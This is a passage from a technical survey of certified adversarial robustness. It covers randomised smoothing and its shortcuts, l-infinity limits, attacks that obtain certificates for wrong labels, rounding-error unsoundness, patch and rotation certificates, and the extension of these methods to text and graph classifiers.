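Noise can also differ between the pixels of one image. If value i gets noise with standard deviation σᵢ, dividing every value by its σᵢ turns the problem into ordinary smoothing with σ = 1. The certificate then covers every change δ for which

√(Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A)

These changes form an ellipsoid, and the largest ball inside it has radius Φ⁻¹(p_A) times the smallest σᵢ. For an image with two values, noise levels of 0.5 and 2, and p_A = 84%, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5. Hong and colleagues also report a second measure that uses the geometric mean of the noise levels, which would be 1 here. This measure describes the ellipsoid's volume, so a change of size 1 to the first value alone could alter the prediction.

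They tested fixed patterns with less noise in the centre of the image, where the object usually is, and patterns learned from the whole training set. The proof holds for both, because the noise doesn't depend on the image. But the gains in certified radius were small, and on CIFAR-10 the fixed patterns lowered certified accuracy.

Their best results come from a network that sets the noise level and a constant offset for every pixel value of each image. With it they report certified accuracy of 62% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, and 65% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.25, where the best earlier method in their comparison had 23%. However, their proof uses the noise and offsets computed from the clean image for every altered version. A defender under attack has only the altered image and so can't compute them. The offsets are a particular problem, because a network that recognises a cat could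 add a cat-like pattern to the image, and the votes would favour "cat" after any small change. These figures therefore don't show how many images the method would protect against a real attack.

### Fewer samples, weaker guarantees

Some methods use fewer samples and still keep the guarantee for each image. A 2024 method by Voracek uses confidence bounds that remain valid whenever sampling stops, so it can stop as soon as the votes are clear enough. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which this method cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds with almost the same certified accuracy. Three methods from 2026 save much more, but none keeps that guarantee.

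*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one forward pass. An earlier surrogate, in Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta's *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), overstated the radius for about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images, by roughly 30% on average, according to that paper's error analysis. To guard against such errors, RRISE runs the full sampling on held-out images, measures how far the surrogate overestimates the winning share, and subtracts a safety margin from all later predictions. With a predicted share of 97%, a margin of five points and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.92), or about 0.35.

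On CIFAR-10, RRISE certified 70.3% of images at some positive radius, compared with 70.9% for sampling with 10,000 copies. Preparing the training data and the surrogate took as much computation as certifying about 50,000 images by sampling. RRISE's guarantee holds only on average over images, and in the main experiments it could fail with a probability of up to 25%. Park and colleagues set the same failure level for sampling to make the comparison fair, whereas Cohen and colleagues had used 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the held-out ones, and an attacked image may not.

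The proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) do cover attacked images, though again only on average. The proxy runs the classifier on a single noisy copy of the image and approves the prediction if the score is above a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold using 200 to 500 unlabelled images, so that on average at most 5% of future images are both approved and given a label that an attack has changed. The risk can be higher for a particular image or class.

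To allow for attacks, they calibrate to a stricter target than 5%. An attack of size r can raise the proxy's chance of approving an image, but the smoothing theorem limits the increase, so the target on clean images becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. Confirming a rate of 0.08% takes about 1,200 calibration images, which is why the standard version certified nothing at r = 0.75.

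For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the proxy had a certified accuracy of 48.5%, compared with 56.1% for full sampling. It ran the network 51 times per image instead of 2,000, using 50 of those runs to choose the label. At a radius of 0.5, its certified accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 47.6% for full sampling. An operator can recover the lost certificates by using full sampling on the images that the proxy rejects, but at the smaller radius the whole process is then only 2.4 times faster than full sampling alone.

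Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, runs the network once on the clean image and estimates how noise would affect the output. It treats the layers before the last as linear near the image, which gives an approximate distribution for the logits. It then replaces this distribution with a simpler one over class probabilities and draws its 100,000 samples from it, which takes little time. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8.

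Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, but their confidence bound applies to the approximate distribution, not to the actual network's votes. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, they report 81.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, compared with 0.8% from direct sampling. Certifying that radius requires the correct class to win at least 84% of the votes. If it did so for 81.1% of the images, 100,000 direct samples would have certified nearly all of them. The method therefore gives no guarantee, either for individual images or on average.

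### The limit for ℓ∞ changes

Every radius so far in this section is an ℓ2 radius. For an image with d pixel values, an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. On a 224×224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/388, about a third of one brightness level.

Conversely, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on such an image requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 samples are classified the same way, the certified ℓ2 radius is only 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

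After Cohen and colleagues' results, many researchers hoped that a different kind of noise would suit the ℓ∞ norm better. Three papers from 2020 showed that it can't help much:

- Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that if a method uses only the share of votes for the correct class, the ℓ∞ radius it can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. This holds for any noise distribution, and Gaussian noise already achieves the best possible rate.
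- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, calculated how much noise a fixed radius requires. To protect every base classifier against ℓ∞ changes of ε, the standard deviation of the noise in at least 99% of the pixel values must grow in proportion to ε√d. In large images, the noise eventually drowns out the content.
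- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, also found that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice, and extended the limit to other norms. For the ℓp norm with p above 2, the radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which becomes 1/√d for ℓ∞.

A simple attack shows where the square root comes from. Raising every pixel value by ε raises the sum of the values by εd, while independent noise makes the sum vary by only about σ√d, so the attack shifts the sum by ε√d/σ standard deviations. A base classifier that used only the sum would detect this shift unless σ were about as large as ε√d, and a proof that works for every base classifier has to cover this one.

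The loss is smaller on CIFAR-10, where √d is 55.4. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, and SmoothAdv with extra training data certifies 63% of images at 0.5, close to the 65% that the best interval-trained networks certify at 2/255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and SmoothAdv certifies 25% of images at 1.75, compared with about 35% for interval-trained networks at 8/255.

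The limit applies to proofs that use only the vote share, so proofs that use more information about the base classifier could avoid it. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) acknowledges that the results make smoothing look like "a doomed method" for high-dimensional problems, but argues that votes under several noise distributions can in principle bring the certificate close to the best possible one. In 2022, Linyi Li and colleagues proposed double sampling, which uses votes under two distributions. They proved that under certain conditions on the base classifier, the certified ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, which would cancel the loss for ℓ∞. Double sampling also increases the computing time, according to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023).

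## What a certificate does not cover

The protection a certificate gives depends on factors outside the proof. The correct label may change within the norm ball, an attacker may use a perturbation outside the ball, the computer may round its numbers, and the certified label may be wrong even for the original image.

### Small changes that should change the answer

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the reverse of an adversarial example: a small change that alters the digit people see while the classifier keeps its old answer. They made such images from MNIST digits with a simple algorithm:

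1. Take a test image, such as a 3, and the training images of another digit.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those training images a little, and pick the version closest to the test image.
3. Move every pixel of the test image towards that version, by at most the ℓ∞ radius.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the norm limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

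| ℓ∞ radius | Made by | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested a CROWN-IBP network on the images with radius 0.4, where its certified accuracy was 87%. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 images from the algorithm, but its label matched the people's on only 63%. On the handmade images, its label matched theirs on 12%, about the same as guessing.

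A radius of 0.4 is very large for MNIST. It lets an attacker darken white strokes to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which is enough to draw a faint new digit over a faded old one. A classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white would undo the change completely. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniformly grey image, so no classifier could certify different labels for two images.

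The obvious remedy is to certify a smaller radius, as certificates for photographs already do. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. This required an ℓ2 change of 19, whereas the smoothing results described earlier stop at a radius of about 3. On CIFAR-10, the labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that about 7% of the images are affected at a radius of 8/255. The problem is therefore modest at today's radii but would grow if certificates covered larger ones.

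No single radius separates the changes a classifier should ignore from those it should react to. Random noise with an ℓ2 size of 19 is imperceptible in the goldfinch photograph, so a classifier should ignore it but react to the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task itself. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, but networks trained for large radii still did worse on the altered images than an undefended network.

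### Certificates for attacked images

An attacker who does not stay within the certified radius can obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this in *Breaking certified defenses* with their Shadow Attack. The attack penalises changes that people notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large average shifts in a colour, and changes that differ between red, green and blue, but it sets no limit on the norm. It produces a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas. Such changes can be large in norm and still look minor. For example, brightening every value of a 224×224 image by five levels is an ℓ2 change of about 7.6.

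The attack on a smoothed classifier follows gradients averaged over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that most copies get the same wrong label. The table compares the average certified radius for natural images with the average for attacked, misclassified ones.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
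| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger certificates than the natural images at every noise level. On ImageNet, the wrong answers had smaller certificates at higher noise levels, perhaps partly because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes there to save computation.

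The attack also worked against interval bounds. For eight large CROWN-IBP networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an average of 28.8% of natural images were correctly labelled and certified. After the attack, 32.7% of the images had a certificate for a wrong label.

These certificates are all true. Every image within the stated distance of the attacked image gets the same label, but the original photograph lies farther away than that. A large radius is therefore not a sign that an image is genuine.

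### Certificates for rotations and shifts

Another response is to prove robustness to changes that a norm ball leaves out, such as shifts and rotations. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel turns some black pixels white, so an ℓ∞ ball large enough to contain the shifted digit would contain almost every possible image. Yet it takes only two numbers to describe any shift and one to describe any rotation.

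DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, takes a range of rotation angles or shifts and computes a simpler, larger set that contains every image they can produce. The verifier DeepPoly then checks the network on that set (*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2020). A tighter set makes a proof more likely. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) reports pixel bounds about 40% narrower than DeepG's on rotated and shifted MNIST digits. Its method took about 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, while DeepG took 2 seconds on ordinary processors.

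Certified training needs bounds that can be computed much faster than this. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier verifiers for geometric transformations, trained networks with it and verified a network for autonomous driving. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) report further gains in speed and precision for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. That team works at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, where the concern is normal operation rather than attack, because an aircraft's camera may sit at a slight angle.

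Randomised smoothing can use random rotations instead of random pixel noise. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10° and 95% of the rotated copies get the same label, the usual formula gives a safe angle of 10° × Φ⁻¹(0.95), or about 16°. But the proof assumes that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the combined angle. This is only roughly true on a pixel grid, because each rotation interpolates new pixel values from their neighbours. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) therefore treats the simple version as a heuristic for rotations and develops separate methods to obtain a guarantee. *TSS* (2020) also matches the randomness to the attack, for example by using random blurring to certify against blur.

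### Certificates for patches

A printed sticker can completely change a small region of an image while leaving the rest unchanged. In 2020 Chiang and colleagues adapted interval bounds to this threat. Their bounds let every pixel under the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and keep the others fixed. Since the patch could be anywhere, the defender has to check every position, or 784 of them for a 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image.

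Derandomised smoothing, which Levine and Feizi published in the same year, replaces random noise with a fixed set of partial views. A network classifies each vertical band of the image separately, and each prediction counts as one vote. With 32 overlapping bands, each four pixels wide, a patch five pixels wide touches at most eight. Switching eight votes from the winner to a rival reduces the lead by 16, so the patch cannot change the result if the winner leads by more than that. Because nothing is random, the certificate has no failure probability.

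*PatchCleanser* (2021) instead covers parts of the image and works with any classifier:

1. Choose a set of masks such that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is.
2. Classify the image under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the answer stays the same throughout, return it.
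4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. One mask hides the patch, so the classifier's label under that mask is correct. If the classifier gives a wrong label under another mask, adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, so the wrong label fails step 3. The procedure therefore returns the correct label wherever the patch is and whatever it shows.

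According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels, which is about 32×32 pixels on a 224×224 image. Unlike most certified defences, it lowers clean accuracy only slightly. But the guarantee does not hold if the patch is larger than the masks allow for, or if the attacker also changes pixels outside the patch.

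### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. A unit that adds 1 to this number and then subtracts the number therefore outputs 0, whereas in 64-bit arithmetic it outputs the exact answer, 1.

Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors to build networks that a complete verifier wrongly declared robust. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) also uses rounding errors to attack verifiers whose proofs are sound in theory. It describes small "detector" units that respond to the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions. An attacker could hide these units in a network so that it passes verification on one computer but misbehaves on another.

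These attacks require a dishonest network designer, but ordinary classifiers can fail too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found violations around test images whose brightness they had adjusted. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, started from unaltered test images, moved each one towards the decision boundary by almost exactly the certified distance, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values. The table shows how often they found an adversarial example that appeared to lie inside the certified ℓ2 radius.

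| Certificate | Classifier | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | Random linear classifiers | about 50% |
| Exact formula | Linear MNIST classifiers | up to 23.24% |
| β-CROWN | MNIST network with one hidden unit | 2.6% |
| Mixed-integer solver | MNIST network with 100 hidden units | 15.83% |
| Randomised smoothing | MNIST network | up to 21.11% |

The rate should be zero in the first four rows, and the smoothed classifier's stated failure probability was 0.1%. But the computer also rounds the size of the change, so some of these examples may lie just outside the ball. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper limit on that size, the rates for linear classifiers fell to about 5% for the random ones and at most 0.16% on MNIST. They did not run this stricter test on the neural networks.

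The attack also targets only the edge of the safe region. For the networks checked by β-CROWN and the solver, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example and then requested a certificate at exactly its distance from the original image. A radius fixed in advance, such as 8/255, would rarely fall so close to the edge. The results show that the implementations are unsound, but they are not evidence that a large share of published certificates is wrong.

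Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not work in general, because the error depends on the classifier and the data. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which a margin of 0.1 was too small. They instead replace each number in the calculation with an interval, round its lower end down and its upper end up, and report the lower end of the final radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. Work on neural networks continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). A full solution must also account for the arithmetic of the computer that runs the network, which may differ from the verifier's.

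### Proofs about wrong answers

Even with exact arithmetic, a certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer is stable. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different label. If the classifier mislabels an image, that nearest image may be one it labels correctly, and the certificate then guarantees that changes within the radius will not correct the error. Researchers avoid this problem in tests by counting only the images that the classifier labels correctly, but when a classifier is in use there are no correct labels to check against.

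Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the image. This is true if the attacker can make changes of any size. But if the defender knows that changes stay below ε, a certificate of radius ε at the received image proves that the classifier would have given the original image the same answer. The answer is then as reliable as the classifier's answers to clean images, though no more so.

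Each certificate also applies to a single image, so another photograph of the same object needs its own. A certified accuracy of 65% on a test set does not give the next photograph a 65% chance of being safe unless it comes from the same source as the test images. GloRo networks offer a broader guarantee, since no two images within ε of each other can receive different labels unless the network abstains on at least one. This guarantees that the labels are consistent, but they may still be wrong.

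Publishing the certified radius can help an attacker, who can skip distances within that radius when searching for an adversarial example. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues describe an attack that uses this information. Its median change to the image was more than 10% smaller than that of comparable attacks. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

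### Whether real attackers stay in the ball

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues examined what attackers of real systems need and could not find a convincing case in which the change to an image had to be undetectable. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. A spammer can design an image from scratch. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

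Attackers may not need to alter an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, they submit ordinary images and wait for a mistake. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this easier. At a radius of 8/255, AD-CERT training certifies 36% of the images but lowers the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from about 91% to 54%. Even if attacks within that radius always fooled the ordinary network, the AD-CERT network would classify more images correctly only if attackers had altered more than about half of them.

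Robustness inside the ball may also do little against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. They fooled it by drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, which took a median of six attempts. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had introduced the norm ball as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would work more widely. By 2018 the best defences were trained directly for the norm ball and did not seem to work against other threats.

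*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defends the norm ball as a minimal test, while accepting that it is "highly limited" and that passing it does not make a system secure. An attacker who can make visible changes can usually make small ones too, so a classifier that fails this test will almost certainly fail a realistic one. An exact limit on the size of the change also lets other researchers prove a claim wrong. The test is also useful when there is no attacker. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases, but a search for the worst case might find it.

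The argument is strongest at small radii. The MNIST results of Tramèr and colleagues show that at a large radius a classifier can pass the test by ignoring changes that matter, so a good classifier no longer has to pass it.

Both sides have recently restated their case. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may amount to "security theater", because users who hear "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, but think a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper mainly about language models, call robustness in the norm ball necessary but not sufficient. They note that it remains largely unsolved after a decade, and argue that researchers who cannot solve a precisely defined problem are unlikely to solve vaguer ones.

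Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They found that all six types of attack they asked about were relevant in practice, but that research often assumed attackers had more access than they really would. This assumption does not weaken a certificate, which holds whatever the attacker knows. But the defender may accept lower accuracy on unaltered images to protect against an attack that never happens.

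Rando and colleagues propose that every paper state whether it aims to secure a real system or to advance scientific understanding. By that distinction, most work on norm-ball certificates is basic research. Certificates for patches and rotations come closer to security and safety engineering, because they cover changes that a sticker or a tilted camera could cause.

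## Why these methods were developed on images

Nearly every proof described so far concerns images, although the definition of an adversarial example does not depend on them. This is partly because images have properties that make small changes easy to define, find and bound, and partly because of which datasets and networks were available at the time. Researchers who later applied the methods to text, graphs and network traffic had to replace whatever depended on images, and their work helps to separate the technical reasons from the historical ones.

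### Pixels share one scale

A norm ball applies the same scale to changes in every input value. This makes sense for an image, where every value is a brightness between 0 and 1, but much less sense for a loan application that lists age, income and postcode. A change of 5 is large for an age, negligible for an income and meaningless for a postcode, so no single ε suits all three.

Pixel values are nearly continuous. An attacker can follow the gradient a short way and round each value to the nearest of 256 levels, which moves it by at most half a level. The result is still a valid image. Language networks represent each word as a vector, and a gradient step away from the vector for "film" usually ends at a point that represents no word.

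Tiny changes to pixels rarely alter an image's correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image file discards them. The change in their panda example matched the smallest step such a file can store.

The precision argument doesn't cover the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, because a change of eight levels survives storage. At that radius, the case rests on the assumption that images very close to one another belong to the same class, which Szegedy and colleagues call "typically valid for computer vision problems". The labelling studies described earlier show that this assumption fails for some images at 8/255 and for many at larger radii. In text, it can fail after a single edit, such as changing "good" to "not good".

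Researchers can crop and scale all images to the same size, which matters because the change δ = x′ − x only exists if x and x′ have the same number of values. If an attacker inserts a word at the start of a review, every later word moves by one place, and comparing the two texts position by position would make them look completely different.

### Images survive heavy noise

Randomised smoothing works only if the base classifier still classifies its input correctly under strong noise. Images contain far more redundancy than sentences do. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a network can average away a lot of the noise.

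Larger images can tolerate more noise. The formula for the certified radius does not include the number of pixels, and a fixed ℓ2 radius is a weaker guarantee for a large image than for a small one. Smoothing might therefore seem to get worse as resolution rises. Cohen and colleagues reply by showing one photograph at 56×56 and at 224×224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The content is much easier to make out in the larger version. Averaging explains why:

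1. Shrink the 224×224 image to 56×56 by averaging each block of 4×4 pixels.
2. Each average combines 16 independent noise values, so the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of √16 = 4, from 0.5 to 0.125.
3. A classifier that copes with σ = 0.5 on small images can therefore cope with σ = 2 on large ones, with the same vote shares and four times the certified radius.

Enlarging an image to 16 times as many pixels makes the ℓ2 norm of the same visible change four times as large, which exactly offsets the fourfold increase in the certified radius r. The ℓ∞ guarantee, r/√d, stays the same because √d also grows fourfold. Certifying 8/255 would take σ of at least 0.8 on the small image and 3.2 on the large one, and these noise levels are about equally hard for the classifier. Higher resolution therefore neither worsens nor solves the problem that smoothing has with ℓ∞ changes.

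### Small datasets and small networks

By 2013, deep networks had done well at recognising both speech and images, and Szegedy and colleagues happened to study images. They used networks trained on MNIST, ImageNet and about ten million pictures from YouTube. Another team had trained the YouTube network, which had roughly a billion weights. Many researchers therefore first learned of adversarial examples as a puzzle about image networks.

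At the time, proof methods worked best on tasks that a small network could solve. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the limit of exact verification at about 100,000 units, and only for networks whose training had restricted what they could learn. MNIST fits easily within this limit, because a network with a few thousand units can classify nearly all its digits correctly. Exact verification would not have been feasible for a task that required millions of units for useful accuracy.

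Shared benchmarks also drew researchers to images. Once most papers reported results on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, anyone with a new method had to use the same images and radii to show an improvement. RobustBench and the verification competition strengthened this habit, which has little to do with the properties of pixels.

### Spam and malware came first

These methods could have been developed on other kinds of data, such as email. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces the first work to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers could alter their emails to get past linear filters. That was ten years before 2014, when the field is commonly believed to have begun.

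Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter completely, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a linear filter to evade it. They measured a change to an email x by its cost,

cost = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ′ − xᵢ|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. If all the costs are equal, this is proportional to the ℓ1 norm. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much harder it is for a spammer to do without one word than another.

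Defences against a worst case are nearly as old. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained linear classifiers to do as well as possible when an adversary deletes the features whose removal does the most damage. They tested the method on spam, where a deleted feature is a missing word, and on handwritten digits, where it is a blank pixel.

Biggio and colleagues also aimed their gradient attack mainly at malware, though they included an example with MNIST digits. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) notes that later researchers used the same kind of optimisation against image networks. Some early work on exact verification did not use images either; Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on aircraft controllers with five inputs.

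These cases show that attacks and proofs do not require images. But each case needed its own description of what an attacker can do, based on knowledge of spam filters, PDF files or aircraft. Norm balls around images gave researchers a common problem they could work on without such knowledge. However, a norm ball may not match what a real attacker can do, as the debate over this choice shows.

### Text: the intervals survive, the ball does not

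If these technical reasons are right, moving to another kind of input should leave the proofs largely intact and force researchers to rebuild the set of allowed changes. This is roughly what happened with text. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word of a film review with a similar one. They turned these choices into intervals:

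1. For each word, list up to eight close neighbours in a set of word vectors built to keep opposites apart, and drop those that make the sentence implausible.
2. Look up the vector that the classifier uses for the original word and for each allowed replacement.
3. Record the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. These define a box that contains all the vectors.
4. Carry the boxes through the network with interval bound propagation.

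A typical review has about 10³¹ allowed versions, and the boxes cover all of them at once. The training loss and the gradual start both carried over from images, but Jia and colleagues slowly widened the boxes instead of raising ε from zero. Using the full boxes from the beginning lowered certified accuracy by five points.

Verifying language networks also required rules for operations that the early image verifiers had not covered. Some language networks multiply two values that are each known only to lie within an interval. The smallest and largest possible results are among the four products of the intervals' endpoints, so multiplying [−1, 2] by [3, 4] gives [−4, 8]. Another rule bounds the softmax, which these networks use to weight words relative to each other.

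The largest change was to the word vectors. A box matches an ℓ∞ ball of images exactly, but a box around a few scattered word vectors includes a lot of empty space. Jia and colleagues therefore added a trainable layer that rearranges the vectors before the boxes are computed. Without it, they could certify at most 52.2% of their development reviews.

With this layer, their best network was certified robust on 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews. Its accuracy under attack was 75.0%, compared with 7.9% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

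The attack was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of candidate reviews. Attacking 1,000 reviews took more than three hours, while computing the certificates took five seconds. Jia and colleagues left out adversarial training because it would have required such a search at every training step. On images, gradients make the search fast enough to use in training. This is largely why adversarial training became the main rival to certified defences.

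A simpler defence would be to treat all similar words as the same word, much as rounding every MNIST pixel to black or white removes small changes. Jia and colleagues found that in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, chains of similar words would merge 19,122 of them into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### A few large edits instead of many small ones

Unlike an ℓ∞ attack, which changes every pixel slightly, typing errors change a few characters completely. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) point out in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* that a box describes such edits poorly, because it also contains sentences in which every character has changed.

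They replaced the box with a simplex, the shape whose corners are the original sentence and every version of it with one edit. To allow δ edits, they moved each edited corner δ times as far from the original. Suppose a sentence has 100 characters, each represented by a single number that an edit raises from 0 to 1. With three edits allowed, a unit that adds up these numbers can reach 100 under the box but only 3 under the simplex, which is the true maximum. After the first layer, they applied the usual interval rules.

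With text, researchers could also try every permitted change to a sentence, which is impossible for an image. Huang and colleagues permitted up to three typing errors per sentence, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. This gives at most about 1.4 million versions of a sentence. A CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 has up to 17 possible levels for each of its 3,072 values, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions. The table gives percentage accuracy on short film reviews. HotFlip is a standard attack that swaps characters.

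| Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | All versions tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typing errors added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The exhaustive check found that the adversarially trained network's true accuracy was 25.8%, although it had seemed slightly more robust than the interval-trained one. HotFlip missed some failures, including one caused by changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times". On images, the gap between PGD and exact verification was much smaller where researchers could measure it. Gradients therefore seem to make attacks on images more reliable as well as faster.

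Interval bounds became looser with depth on text, as they had on images. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they were too loose to use on BERT, a widely used language model with many layers. Smoothing avoids this problem because it only counts votes. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a certified method for text that, like smoothing, works with any model.

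SAFER, a smoothing method for text from 2020, keeps the vote used in image smoothing but replaces Gaussian noise with random synonyms. This noise suits language less well than Gaussian noise suits pixels. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, which proposes a competing method, reports that SAFER's noise has to link many words with unrelated meanings, and that clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as the defence was strengthened.

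### Graphs and network traffic

A graph consists of nodes and links between them, such as scientific papers and their citations. An attacker adds or deletes links, and a link can't be changed slightly. Smoothing can still work if the noise flips entries at random and the certificate counts how many entries the attacker may change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version for discrete data by Lee and colleagues, which keeps each entry with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values, all equally likely.

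Treating all entries alike suits pixels but damages a graph, because most possible links don't exist. A graph with 1,000 nodes and 3,000 links has 499,500 possible links. Flipping each entry with a probability of 1% deletes about 30 real links and adds about 4,965 false ones, which leaves more false links than real ones.

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) solves this with noise that adds links much less often than it deletes them. If the probability of adding a link is 0.01%, the same graph gains only about 50 false links, even if the noise deletes a large share of the real ones. The time to compute the certificate from the votes does not grow with the size of the graph or the number of possible values per entry. With Gaussian noise on pixels, the certificate is a short formula, so computing time is hardly a problem.

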